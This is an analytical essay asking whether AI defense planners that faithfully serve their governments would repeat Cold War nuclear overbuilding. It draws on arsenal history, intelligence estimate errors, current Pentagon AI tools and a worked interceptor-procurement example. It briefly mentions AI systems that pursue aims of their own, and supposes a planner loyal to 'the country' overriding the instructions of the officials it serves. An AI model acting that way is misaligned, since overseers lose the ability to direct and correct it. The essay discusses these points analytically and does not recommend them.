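# Would AI Defense Planners Repeat the Nuclear Overbuilding of the Cold War?

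## The nuclear build-up and the question it raises about AI planners

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union began in the 1940s and lasted until the end of the Cold War. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that more than 125,000 nuclear warheads have been built since 1945, 53 percent of them American and 44 percent Soviet or Russian. Leaders of both countries later came to see the build-up as excessive. Yet most of the officers, analysts and scientists behind it were loyally doing the work their governments had given them.

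Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day take over parts of that work: judging what a rival has, working out what forces the state needs in reply, and drafting the plans and budgets. No state has yet handed force planning to AI, so we can only infer what would happen if rival states did. The nuclear build-up is a natural place to begin because loyal human planners faced the same tasks and left a long record of what they did.

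### How the arsenals grew

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By 1953 it and the United States had both developed thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than earlier fission weapons. The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960, according to counts that the U.S. government declassified in the 1990s. It peaked at 31,255 at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). That count covers everything from warheads on intercontinental missiles to short-range battlefield weapons, and it includes inactive warheads in depots but not retired ones.

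The Soviet stockpile peaked almost twenty years later, in 1986, and its size is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment puts it at over 40,700 warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, put it at 45,000, 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed. Either count is far larger than the American stockpile of 23,317 that year.

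Bombers were the first means of delivering nuclear weapons, and long-range missiles on land and in submarines joined them around 1960. By the late 1960s the United States had stopped adding missiles and begun putting more warheads on each, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet side, dates the first Soviet MIRVed missile to 1974 and finds that Moscow was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. The total American stockpile was by then below its 1967 peak, so a falling total can hide an increase in warheads on the weapons that matter most to the other side.

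### What "more than required" means

Overbuilding means acquiring more weapons than the state's own declared purpose for them requires. Political scientists have a broader test. Charles Glaser calls arming suboptimal when a state's decision to build up is "poorly matched to its security environment". *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adopts this definition. Applying Glaser's test requires judging how dangerous the world really was. To test for overbuilding, one accepts the government's stated purpose for the weapons and works out how many it requires.

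From the mid-1960s, the declared purpose of the U.S. nuclear arsenal was "assured destruction". Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, defined this as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a first strike. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two of his analysts, later recalled the department's standard as the ability to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry. By their calculations, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book reproduces, 100 one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise those figures to only 21 and 72 percent, and returns diminished sharply beyond that.

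A planner with this purpose can calculate how many weapons are enough and stop there. Leitenberg (2026) observes that large cities and the industry around them do not move, so the list of targets is more or less constant and the arithmetic is not difficult. McNamara did this arithmetic publicly in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

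A state that wants 400 warheads to reach their targets must own more than 400, because some would be lost in an enemy first strike, some would fail, and defenses might stop others. Even so, this leaves much of a stockpile of over 31,000 unexplained.

The better defense of the American arsenal is that it had other purposes. McNamara held from the start that a deterrent "was not, in itself, enough", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, and he wanted forces that a president could use selectively if war came. Thousands of weapons were in Europe to protect allies. In a WGBH interview, *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, McNamara recalled cutting the planned number to 7,000. Paul Nitze, then Secretary of the Navy, went further and regarded American superiority as stabilizing in itself, a view his biographer traces in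 *Preponderance Lost*. Another purpose was "damage limitation", the aim of reducing American deaths by destroying Soviet weapons or intercepting them.

These purposes weaken the charge of overbuilding but do not refute it. McNamara told the president in 1965 that, however large American forces became, they could not provide anything close to perfect protection against the forces he expected the Soviets to have, and that Moscow could offset any improvement at lower cost. The aim of protection gives planners no number of weapons at which to stop. The stockpile clearly exceeded what assured destruction required, but whether it was excessive as a whole depends on which of the declared aims one counts. Much of it also predates the assured-destruction standard, since the United States already had 25,540 warheads in 1962.

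The Soviet government published no comparable figure for how much would be enough, so the argument that it overbuilt by its own standard rests largely on what its leaders said and did in the 1980s.

### From estimate to budget

American weapons came out of a four-step process that began with an estimate, an intelligence judgment of what forces a rival has or will have. The most authoritative kind was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgment of all US intelligence agencies, with dissents in footnotes. The CIA's Office of National Estimates drafted NIEs from 1950 to 1973. But through most of the 1950s it relied on the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force to cover Soviet military programs, as Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The services that would operate the new weapons therefore had a large part in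 describing the threat.

Planners used the estimate to derive a requirement, the number and kind of weapons needed for a given task. The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of their commanders, set the requirements, and in the 1960s McNamara's civilian analysts checked them. A program then turned the requirement into a schedule of missiles, aircraft and submarines over several years. Funding the program through the budget required the president's approval and votes in Congress.

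The U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum from McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, shows most of the chain. The services had proposed spending $50.5 billion on these forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He set out the latest intelligence estimates, which projected between 500 and 800 operational Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970 against 1,054 American ones, and considered whether American forces could still carry out assured destruction after a Soviet surprise attack. On that basis, he held the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at 1,000 missiles, turned down the Army's $12.7 billion plan to deploy the Nike-X missile defense in full, and refused to start full development of a new Air Force bomber. But he also recommended replacing older Minuteman missiles with improved models,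 including one designed to carry MIRVs, so the number of warheads could still grow under his limit on missiles.

The weapon a service wanted could also influence how intelligence was interpreted. In the dispute over Nike-X, the Joint Chiefs cited ambiguous evidence about a new Soviet defensive system as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build their own. Later information showed that the Soviet system was weak, according to a historical summary by the U.S. State Department.

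Historians know much less about the chain of decisions in Moscow. In outline, the General Staff set out what the armed forces needed, weapons designers and the defense-industry ministries proposed projects, and a small circle of party leaders decided, with no legislature able to cut the spending. It is hard to establish how much estimates of American forces influenced those decisions. The record is incomplete even for plans announced publicly. In January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000, and the Chief of the General Staff helped present it the next day. The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) reports that Soviet participants still disagree about where the plan came from.

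### The puzzle, and the question about AI

Disloyalty does not explain this history well, because loyal people can make decisions that are reasonable on the evidence but turn out to be unnecessary. Garthoff describes intelligence officers who leaned toward the more threatening reading because they thought it prudent, since an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean more protection than necessary. The same thing happened earlier with the atomic bomb. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany would get one first, and they were right to press for it given what they knew in 1942. Hitler had decided that June against an all-out effort to build one.

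Leaders were often dismayed by the build-up. Johnson told a gathering in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how far off American guesses about Soviet missiles were. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said. Gorbachev's government adopted a standard of "reasonable sufficiency" in 1986 and 1987, which implied that its existing forces were more than sufficient.

Two terms allow one to carry the puzzle over to AI. A principal is the person or body whose instructions and aims an agent serves. For a defense planner this might be a minister, a president or, more loosely, the state. Intent alignment is the property of an AI system that tries to do what its principal wants. The word "tries" matters, since an intent-aligned system can still be misinformed, or can carry out faithfully an instruction that its principal will regret. Much concern about AI is about systems that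 lack this property and pursue aims of their own. Suppose instead that the technical problem is solved, and that Washington and its rivals each have AI planners that do try to serve them. Which causes of the Cold War excess would then go, and which would stay? (Whether people would gradually lose influence over institutions that run on AI labor, as the gradual disempowerment argument holds, is a separate matter.)

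There are six candidate causes of the overbuilding. First, organizational self-interest led services and agencies to pursue budgets, missions and their own survival beyond what their principals wanted. Second, threat inflation made the rival's forces or intentions appear greater than the evidence supported. The "missile gap" is an example, and in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled finding that it was the reverse of what the public believed. Third, officials planned for the most dangerous plausible rival instead of the most likely one. Fourth, each side built up in response to the other's actual or expected build-up, a process McNamara named "action-reaction" in a speech the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). Fifth, contractors that depended on weapons sales pressed governments to buy more. Sixth, civilian checks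 were weak, and elected leaders, budget offices, legislatures, independent scientists and the public could not or did not refuse enough of what the military requested.

### What one historical case can show

The question about AI planners is a conjecture based on a historical case. If most Cold War planners served their states faithfully, the nuclear build-up is a counterexample to the claim that faithful planners build only what their state needs. It also suggests mechanisms to look for elsewhere. However, it cannot show how likely AI planners would be to do the same. It is also hard to tell how much each of the six causes contributed to the excess, because they overlapped in the same two rival states over the same decades.

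Other nuclear states built far fewer warheads. Kristensen and Norris put the British peak at about 500 in the 1970s and the French stockpile at about 540 in 1992. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts China's arsenal, the largest after those of Russia and the United States, at about 620 at the beginning of 2026. These states presumably had loyal planners too, so loyal planners and nuclear weapons are not enough to produce tens of thousands of warheads. The comparison is limited, though, because Britain and France were also smaller economies under American protection, and it isolates none of the six causes.

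Hindsight also makes the build-up hard to judge. The harshest verdicts on the arsenals came after the feared war had failed to happen, and a defender of the build-up can reply that nobody knows whether a much smaller force would have deterred equally well. McNamara's figure of 400 is valuable because he gave it during the arms race.

Applying lessons from human planners to AI systems adds more uncertainty. Human planners had careers, attachments to their service and a fear of being the one who missed an attack. AI systems may lack some of these traits and may pick up others from their training. The Bulletin article applies nuclear history to AI, but it discusses states racing to build AI rather than AI systems doing defense planning.

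Nuclear weapons are also unusual in that, for one important purpose, adding more beyond a certain point helps little. Planners of drones, interceptors or conventional missiles seldom have such a point to guide them, because how many they need depends on what the rival fields. Overbuilding these weapons would be harder to recognize, whether people or AI systems did the planning.

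## What an AI defense planner is and whom it serves

An AI defense planner is an AI system that drafts estimates, requirements, war plans or budgets for a state, whether or not a person approves each step. These systems can have very different amounts of influence. A colonel who corrects a program's first draft still exercises most of the judgment, but gives up most of it if the program instead revises the whole plan every night and sends an alert once a month.

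### Three roles for AI in planning

Armed forces could use AI as a question-answering tool, a drafting staff or a planning agent. A defense ministry might want to know how many missiles a rival will have in five years and what to buy in response.

With a question-answering tool, an analyst asks about the rival's missile factories, and the system finds and summarizes the relevant reports. The analyst still decides what to ask, how far to trust the answer and what to write, but the system selects the evidence. If its summary omits a report that gives reasons to doubt the factories can keep to their schedule, the analyst may never learn that the report exists. Such a tool is not yet a defense planner, but it can influence human planners.

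An AI planner that serves as a drafting staff writes the estimate and options for responding, and an official approves, edits or rejects them. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes demonstrations of a battlefield version by Palantir, an American data company. An analyst asks a chatbot which enemy unit may be present, and it suggests an armored battalion. It then proposes an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. The commander makes the final decision, but chooses from a list that the system wrote. In force planning, the system would similarly choose the assumptions (how fast the rival builds, how many of its missiles work), the alternatives to consider and the number in the draft. An official who disagreed would need time and grounds to change the draft.

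A planning agent would run the whole cycle with only occasional review, following incoming intelligence, revising the estimate, recalculating the requirement and adjusting the budget proposal. It would therefore decide when new evidence matters, what to examine next and what deserves a person's attention. People would still set the aims and could intervene. Scale AI, a company that sells AI systems to the U.S. military, advocates a move in this direction. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes the commander moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which means supervising a process instead of approving each step.

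Human review should be easier in force planning than in targeting, because officials have months to prepare a budget but may have only minutes to decide on a strike. But reviewers must be able to do the work themselves. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment in which about 20 people using AI matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If planning staffs shrank on a similar scale, few officials would be left who could make their own estimate and notice if the system's was wrong.

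### What armed forces use in late 2026

Most of the public evidence is American, and most of it concerns question-answering and drafting. The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models that the Pentagon opened to its workforce in December 2025. By June 2026 more than 1.6 million people had used it, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026). A senior official later reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). In June the office also began moving onto the portal a tool that does the simplest kind of question-answering, searching more than 50,000 defense policy documents.

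Drafting is another common use of AI. The portal's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified "planning, policy, logistics and administration", according to a Pentagon release quoted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). Officials also use AI to generate reports that Congress requires (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, quotes an Army release in which a doctrine writer likens the AI to "a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not know everything.

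Pentagon staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the portal by June, but that is poor evidence that agents are planning anything, because the word "agent" covers many modest programs. One such program, described in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, cut a cyber task at an Army division from 100 hours to 15. CDAO also announced at the portal's launch that the portal's tools were certified for controlled unclassified information, a category below secret, so staff could not have used them at first to draft a secret intelligence estimate or war plan.

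Palantir's Maven Smart System runs on classified networks. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps commanders choose targets and the weapons to strike them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is used by every U.S. combatant command, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or specialty. NATO's version became fully operational on June 22, 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). CSIS reviewed Palantir documents that list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's functions. Deliberate planning is the military's term for preparing war plans before a crisis.

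Frank Whitworth, who headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, expected Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting," he said. The machine-generated intelligence was a plan, and it concerned one type of report.

Thunderforge is the project closest to war planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, and that the Indo-Pacific and European commands would be the first users. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that in June the Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use it in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Tadross and Jonker wrote in January 2026 that its agents "will be designed" to run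 thousands of simulations overnight to test possible courses of action, so at least part of the system was not yet built. Scale AI's marketing now claims 36 percent faster planning. CDAO also lists a project called Agent Network, which covers agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but describes it as development and experimentation.

These systems mainly help commanders use the forces they already have. But a war plan that calls for more munitions than the stockpile holds is also an argument for buying more, and the Pentagon is starting to combine data on operations with data on supplies and budgets. In September 2026 its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. His department is working to add readiness, supply and budget data to Maven, according to Defense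 One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

There is less evidence of AI being used to set requirements and budgets. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency wants predictive software to inform its purchases before shortages become urgent. Scale AI's *US Public Sector* page offers products for budget analysis, funding allocation and threat assessment, but doesn't show whether the Pentagon uses them. None of these sources describes an AI system deciding how many missiles, ships or interceptors the United States should own. One obstacle is access to data. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how AI could help with ammunition resupply and planning air sorties, and found that getting the data was harder than writing the software. Much of the data sits in individual units'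 slides and spreadsheets.

The best public evidence about China is indirect. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The commentary also describes Chinese work on using AI to support decisions about attacks on an enemy's command systems and to coordinate drones. Requests for proposals show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what it uses, and the lack of requests for AI in nuclear decisions doesn't show whether AI helps draft Chinese estimates or budgets. Public evidence about Russian planning is scarcer.

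*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not restrict AI's role in deciding how many weapons to build.

### Who the principal is

Suppose a planning system does faithfully try to do what its principal wants. That principal could be the head of government, the defense ministry, one of the armed services or the office that wrote the system's instructions. Calling the principal "the state" leaves it largely unclear whose wishes the system would follow, because a state acts only through its officials and they want different things.

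The law usually ranks the people and institutions that an AI planner serves. An air force answers to the ministry and the ministry to the head of government, so an obedient system in the air force should drop a program that the leader has forbidden. But leaders give no orders on most planning questions, so the system works from the instructions it has, which someone fairly junior may have written.

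Those instructions include the system prompt, the text a model receives before any user's question. An office that writes "plan against the largest attack the rival could mount" in the system prompt has decided much of the answer before anyone asks for a number. U.S. procurement rules have begun to cover such instructions. Under a White House budget office memo of December 2025, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the system prompts and fine-tuning (additional training) it has applied. The Pentagon issued contract templates for these rules in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. It also requires models to be truthful and politically neutral, but a model could meet both requirements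 and still serve only the air force's aims.

The company that developed the model may also have a say over what a military customer's AI does. Anthropic, whose Claude models have powered Maven's language functions, refused in 2026 to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of them because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Neither restriction would affect how many missiles a model recommends.

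China has a clearer answer on paper. Under what AI Frontiers calls the "Chairman Responsibility System", authority to launch nuclear weapons rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. Chinese leaders want AI that helps them steer operations from Beijing. Even so, one man cannot write every instruction, and the departments below him would have to interpret what he wants. (Whether AI forces loyal to one leader would remove a check on that leader is a separate problem.)

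### How many interceptors do we need?

An invented example shows how much the choice of principal can matter. A country fears an attack with conventional missiles and wants to know how many interceptors it needs. Three equally obedient AI systems work on the question, one each for the treasury, the air force and the president. All three have the same intelligence estimate that in a war the rival would most likely fire 100 missiles and could fire at most 300.

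They also agree on the technology. An interceptor costs $4 million and has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The defender has no time to see whether one shot has hit before firing another, so must decide in advance how many interceptors to fire at each missile. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that a missile gets past *n* interceptors is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 20 percent for one, 4 percent for two, 0.8 percent for three and 0.16 percent for four.

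The treasury wants each interceptor to prevent damage worth more than its price. It values preventing one hit at $20 million, after allowing for the chance that war never comes. The most likely attack has 100 missiles. The first interceptor used against each missile prevents 0.8 of a hit on average, worth $16 million. A second would prevent another 0.16 of a hit, worth $3.2 million, which is less than its price, so the treasury's system recommends 100 interceptors, one per missile.

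The air force has orders to keep its bases working throughout a war. It wants no more than 5 percent of missiles to get through on average, even in the largest attack. Meeting that standard takes two interceptors per missile, so its system calculates that the air force needs 600 interceptors.

The president mainly wants to be able to resist blackmail by an enemy threatening a small strike on the capital, and relies on the threat of retaliation to deter larger attacks. The requirement is at least a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 missiles in a small strike. Three interceptors per missile give a 67 percent chance and four give 92 percent, so this system's answer is 200 interceptors.

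| The system serves | Attack it plans for | Interceptors per missile | Answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 100 missiles | 1 | 100 | $400 million |
| Air force | 300 missiles | 2 | 600 | $2.4 billion |
| President | 50 missiles | 4 | 200 | $800 million |

The answers differ because each principal means something different by "need", not because any system lied, inflated the threat or pursued an aim of its own. The ranking could also change. A president who had promised to protect every city might want more interceptors than the air force, and a treasury that valued preventing a hit at $30 million would find the second interceptor worth buying and answer 200.

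If the government's declared purpose is the president's, buying the air force's 600 would be overbuilding by a factor of three. But the government also gave the air force the job of defending the bases. There was a similar gap during the Cold War, when the American services proposed spending almost twice as much on strategic forces in 1965 as McNamara recommended. Organizational self-interest may account for part of that difference, but the air force example suggests that some of it could remain even if the planners had no self-interest.

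A capable system might avoid the problem by saying that the question is ambiguous and giving all three numbers with their assumptions. That would improve on a staff paper that defends a single figure, and recalculating for a different aim would take almost no effort. But someone would still have to choose among the numbers, and the air force could send the ministry only the figure of 600. A system that served the air force would have no clear reason to send the ministry the other two.

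The government could instead make every planning system serve the president. That would work where the president's aims were precise enough to use in calculations, but few leaders say how high a chance of a missile getting through they would accept. The system would have to infer the figure from speeches and past decisions, so a judgment that belongs to an elected leader would pass to the system without anyone having decided it should.

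A system loyal to the country as a whole, and to no single office, would have to decide for itself whether the treasury, the air force or the president was right about the country's interests. It would then have to act against the instructions of the others, who could reasonably call that disobedience.

Testing the systems for disloyalty would not reveal the source of the disagreement, because all three would pass. An auditor would have to compare their instructions, and would also have to ask each system the question many times, because current models can give different answers to the same question. When Jensen and colleagues asked eight models each of their nuclear crisis questions five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Those questions called for policy choices rather than arithmetic, but choosing which attack to plan for is also a policy choice.

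## Threat inflation in Cold War intelligence estimates

In the interceptor example, the treasury, the air force and the president disagreed about what to buy but shared one estimate of the rival's missiles. American officials in the Cold War often had no shared estimate, because their intelligence agencies disagreed about how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have. When the agencies did agree, their figures were sometimes wrong by hundreds.

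Analysts could read the evidence sensibly and still overestimate a rival's forces, so not every forecast that turned out too high was threat inflation. To identify inflation, historians have to compare a forecast with both what the rival built and what analysts could reasonably have concluded at the time. They can now do this for much of the Cold War. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* reports that the agency began releasing its old estimates on the Soviet Union in the early 1990s and released 80 on strategic forces in November 1994.

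### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957, the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would field 700 to 800 heavy bombers, the kind that could reach the United States. According to Garthoff, it never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. The forecasts for tankers were even further off. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience with aerial refueling. It acquired no more than about 70.

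U.S. Air Force projections of Soviet bomber numbers caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap", and the CIA at first accepted them. CIA analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories, partly using photographs from U-2 spy planes, and by 1958 their work had brought the forecasts down.

By then missiles had become a new worry. Until March 1957 the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. But the Soviets tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik in October. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four in 1961.

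One important clue before 1961 was a long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958 and 1959, but the agencies disagreed about what it meant. CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the program had run into trouble, while Air Force analysts thought the missile already worked and the Soviets were rapidly deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first model, the SS-6, and were waiting for a better one.

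Air Force intelligence was also the most alarmed about what Moscow would do with its missiles. Its chief dissented from a December 1960 estimate, reprinted in CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. He warned of "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which the Soviets might sense an advantage and make the United States choose between war and backing down. A crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba did come within two years, but Moscow backed down, and Garthoff traces the crisis to Soviet weakness in strategic weapons.

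### Where the estimates were too low

While the agencies overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, they underestimated those that could reach Europe. They expected the Soviet medium jet bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft by 1958, but by 1960 it had more than twice that number. In 1960 they estimated the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers, but the force reached 709.

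After the missile gap collapsed, the forecasts for ICBMs also became too low. The NIEs compare with Garthoff's figures for the actual force as follows:

| NIE issued | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | About 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
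| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

U.S. intelligence agencies agreed in 1964 that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. In 1965 they assumed it wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and ignored other reasons for building missiles. Even the Air Force, whose forecasts were usually the highest, expected the Soviets to have no more than 900 ICBMs by mid-1970. The CIA history concludes that the agencies failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

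According to the same history, the forecasts of the 1960s fell short by about as many launchers as the earlier ones had overshot. The shortfall was much smaller in proportion to the actual force (700 missiles expected and 1,371 found, compared with 500 expected and four found). But a planner estimating how many American missiles would survive an attack needs the absolute number of Soviet missiles, and by that measure the forecasts of the two periods were about equally bad.

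The low forecasts are strong evidence against the simplest account of threat inflation, in which analysts always produce whatever number would justify more weapons. They also damaged trust in the estimates. According to the Wilson Center, officials in the intelligence agencies and the Johnson administration began to see the NIEs as problematic in the mid-1960s, partly because the Soviet arsenal had grown unexpectedly. Garthoff argues that these mistakes made the next decade's alarm worse.

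### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let a panel of outsiders use the agencies' secret data to write a rival to the official estimate. Some members of a presidential advisory board had proposed the exercise because they thought the National Intelligence Estimates understated the Soviet threat. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, known as Team B, and Paul Nitze was one of its advisers.

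Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers deliberately chose people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They gave the panel at most twelve weeks and asked it to determine whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) suggested, but not whether there was a good case that they were less threatening.

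Team B concluded that the NIEs had consistently underestimated Soviet programs, and it blamed mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and plans as we do. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too. The panel believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win one, and it warned that the threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

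Many of Team B's specific claims proved wrong. According to Garthoff, Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the Soviets had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defense that the Soviets never fielded. It also denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Intelligence agencies had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. Someone who reasons this way can find cause for worry whether or not there is evidence.

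Steven Rosen of Harvard defended the Team B exercise in his comments on Garthoff's study. He granted that some of the projections were wrong but argued that the exercise had forced analysts to consider that Soviet leaders might think differently about nuclear weapons. The missile forecasts of the 1960s support him on that point. Richard Betts of Columbia saw value in making rival biases explicit but regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully confronted each other's arguments.

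The main technical dispute of the period was about missile accuracy. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos, and a warhead had to land close to a silo to destroy it. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* cites the CIA's February 1976 review of its own record, *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, for the intelligence agencies' estimates at the time. The agencies put the radius at about 470 meters for the newest Soviet missiles and thought the next generation might achieve 280 meters in the early 1980s.

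The Soviets began testing improved missiles in late 1977, well ahead of that schedule. The agencies judged that these missiles had an accuracy radius of only 220 to 280 meters, and by 1978 they expected Minuteman to be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Politicians and analysts began to warn of a "window of vulnerability", several years when Moscow could threaten to destroy most American land-based missiles before the United States had new ones.

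Podvig checked these figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party leadership on the defense industry. Soviet planners put the radius for the improved missiles at roughly 350 to 430 meters. With a radius of 400 meters instead of 250, half the warheads land within an area about two and a half times as large. In 1981 the agencies estimated that an attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. His accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometers, but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers from Soviet missile bases, so accuracy in a real attack would probably have been worse.

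Garthoff and Podvig disagree about how much Team B contributed to this mistake. Podvig notes that NIEs generally assumed more accurate Soviet missiles after 1976, and he believes Team B also influenced what the agencies wrote about Soviet intentions. Garthoff attributes the change in accuracy estimates to the test flights and thinks Team B's direct effect was small.

The sources also differ on the early 1970s. Garthoff, relying largely on a 1989 CIA review, says the agencies underestimated Soviet accuracy in those years. But Kataev's papers give an error radius of 650 to 700 meters for the first MIRVed missiles, which would mean that the agencies' estimate of 470 meters overstated Soviet accuracy. The Soviet figures deserve more weight because the CIA's reviewers did not have them.

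Even if the agencies had been right about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, American submarines and bombers could still have retaliated, as the NIEs noted. The agencies revised their accuracy estimates by early 1984, and their next estimate postponed the date of Minuteman's vulnerability to the early 1990s.

According to Garthoff, the 1989 review *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* found that every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecasts for the number of warheads were too high.

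By 1982, CIA analysts had noticed that each Soviet program looked plausible separately, but building all of them would have required a massive and very unlikely increase in spending. The analysts could not tell which programs Moscow would cut, so the forecasts stayed as they were. In 1986, the head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis unsuccessfully proposed a footnote to explain this to readers. In December 1988, the CIA and the other agencies still expected the Soviets to modernize all their intercontinental forces extensively. According to Garthoff, Moscow had already scaled back several of the programs involved.

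### Four causes of error

The cases suggest four causes, which are missing information, prudent hedging, mirror-imaging and institutional interest.

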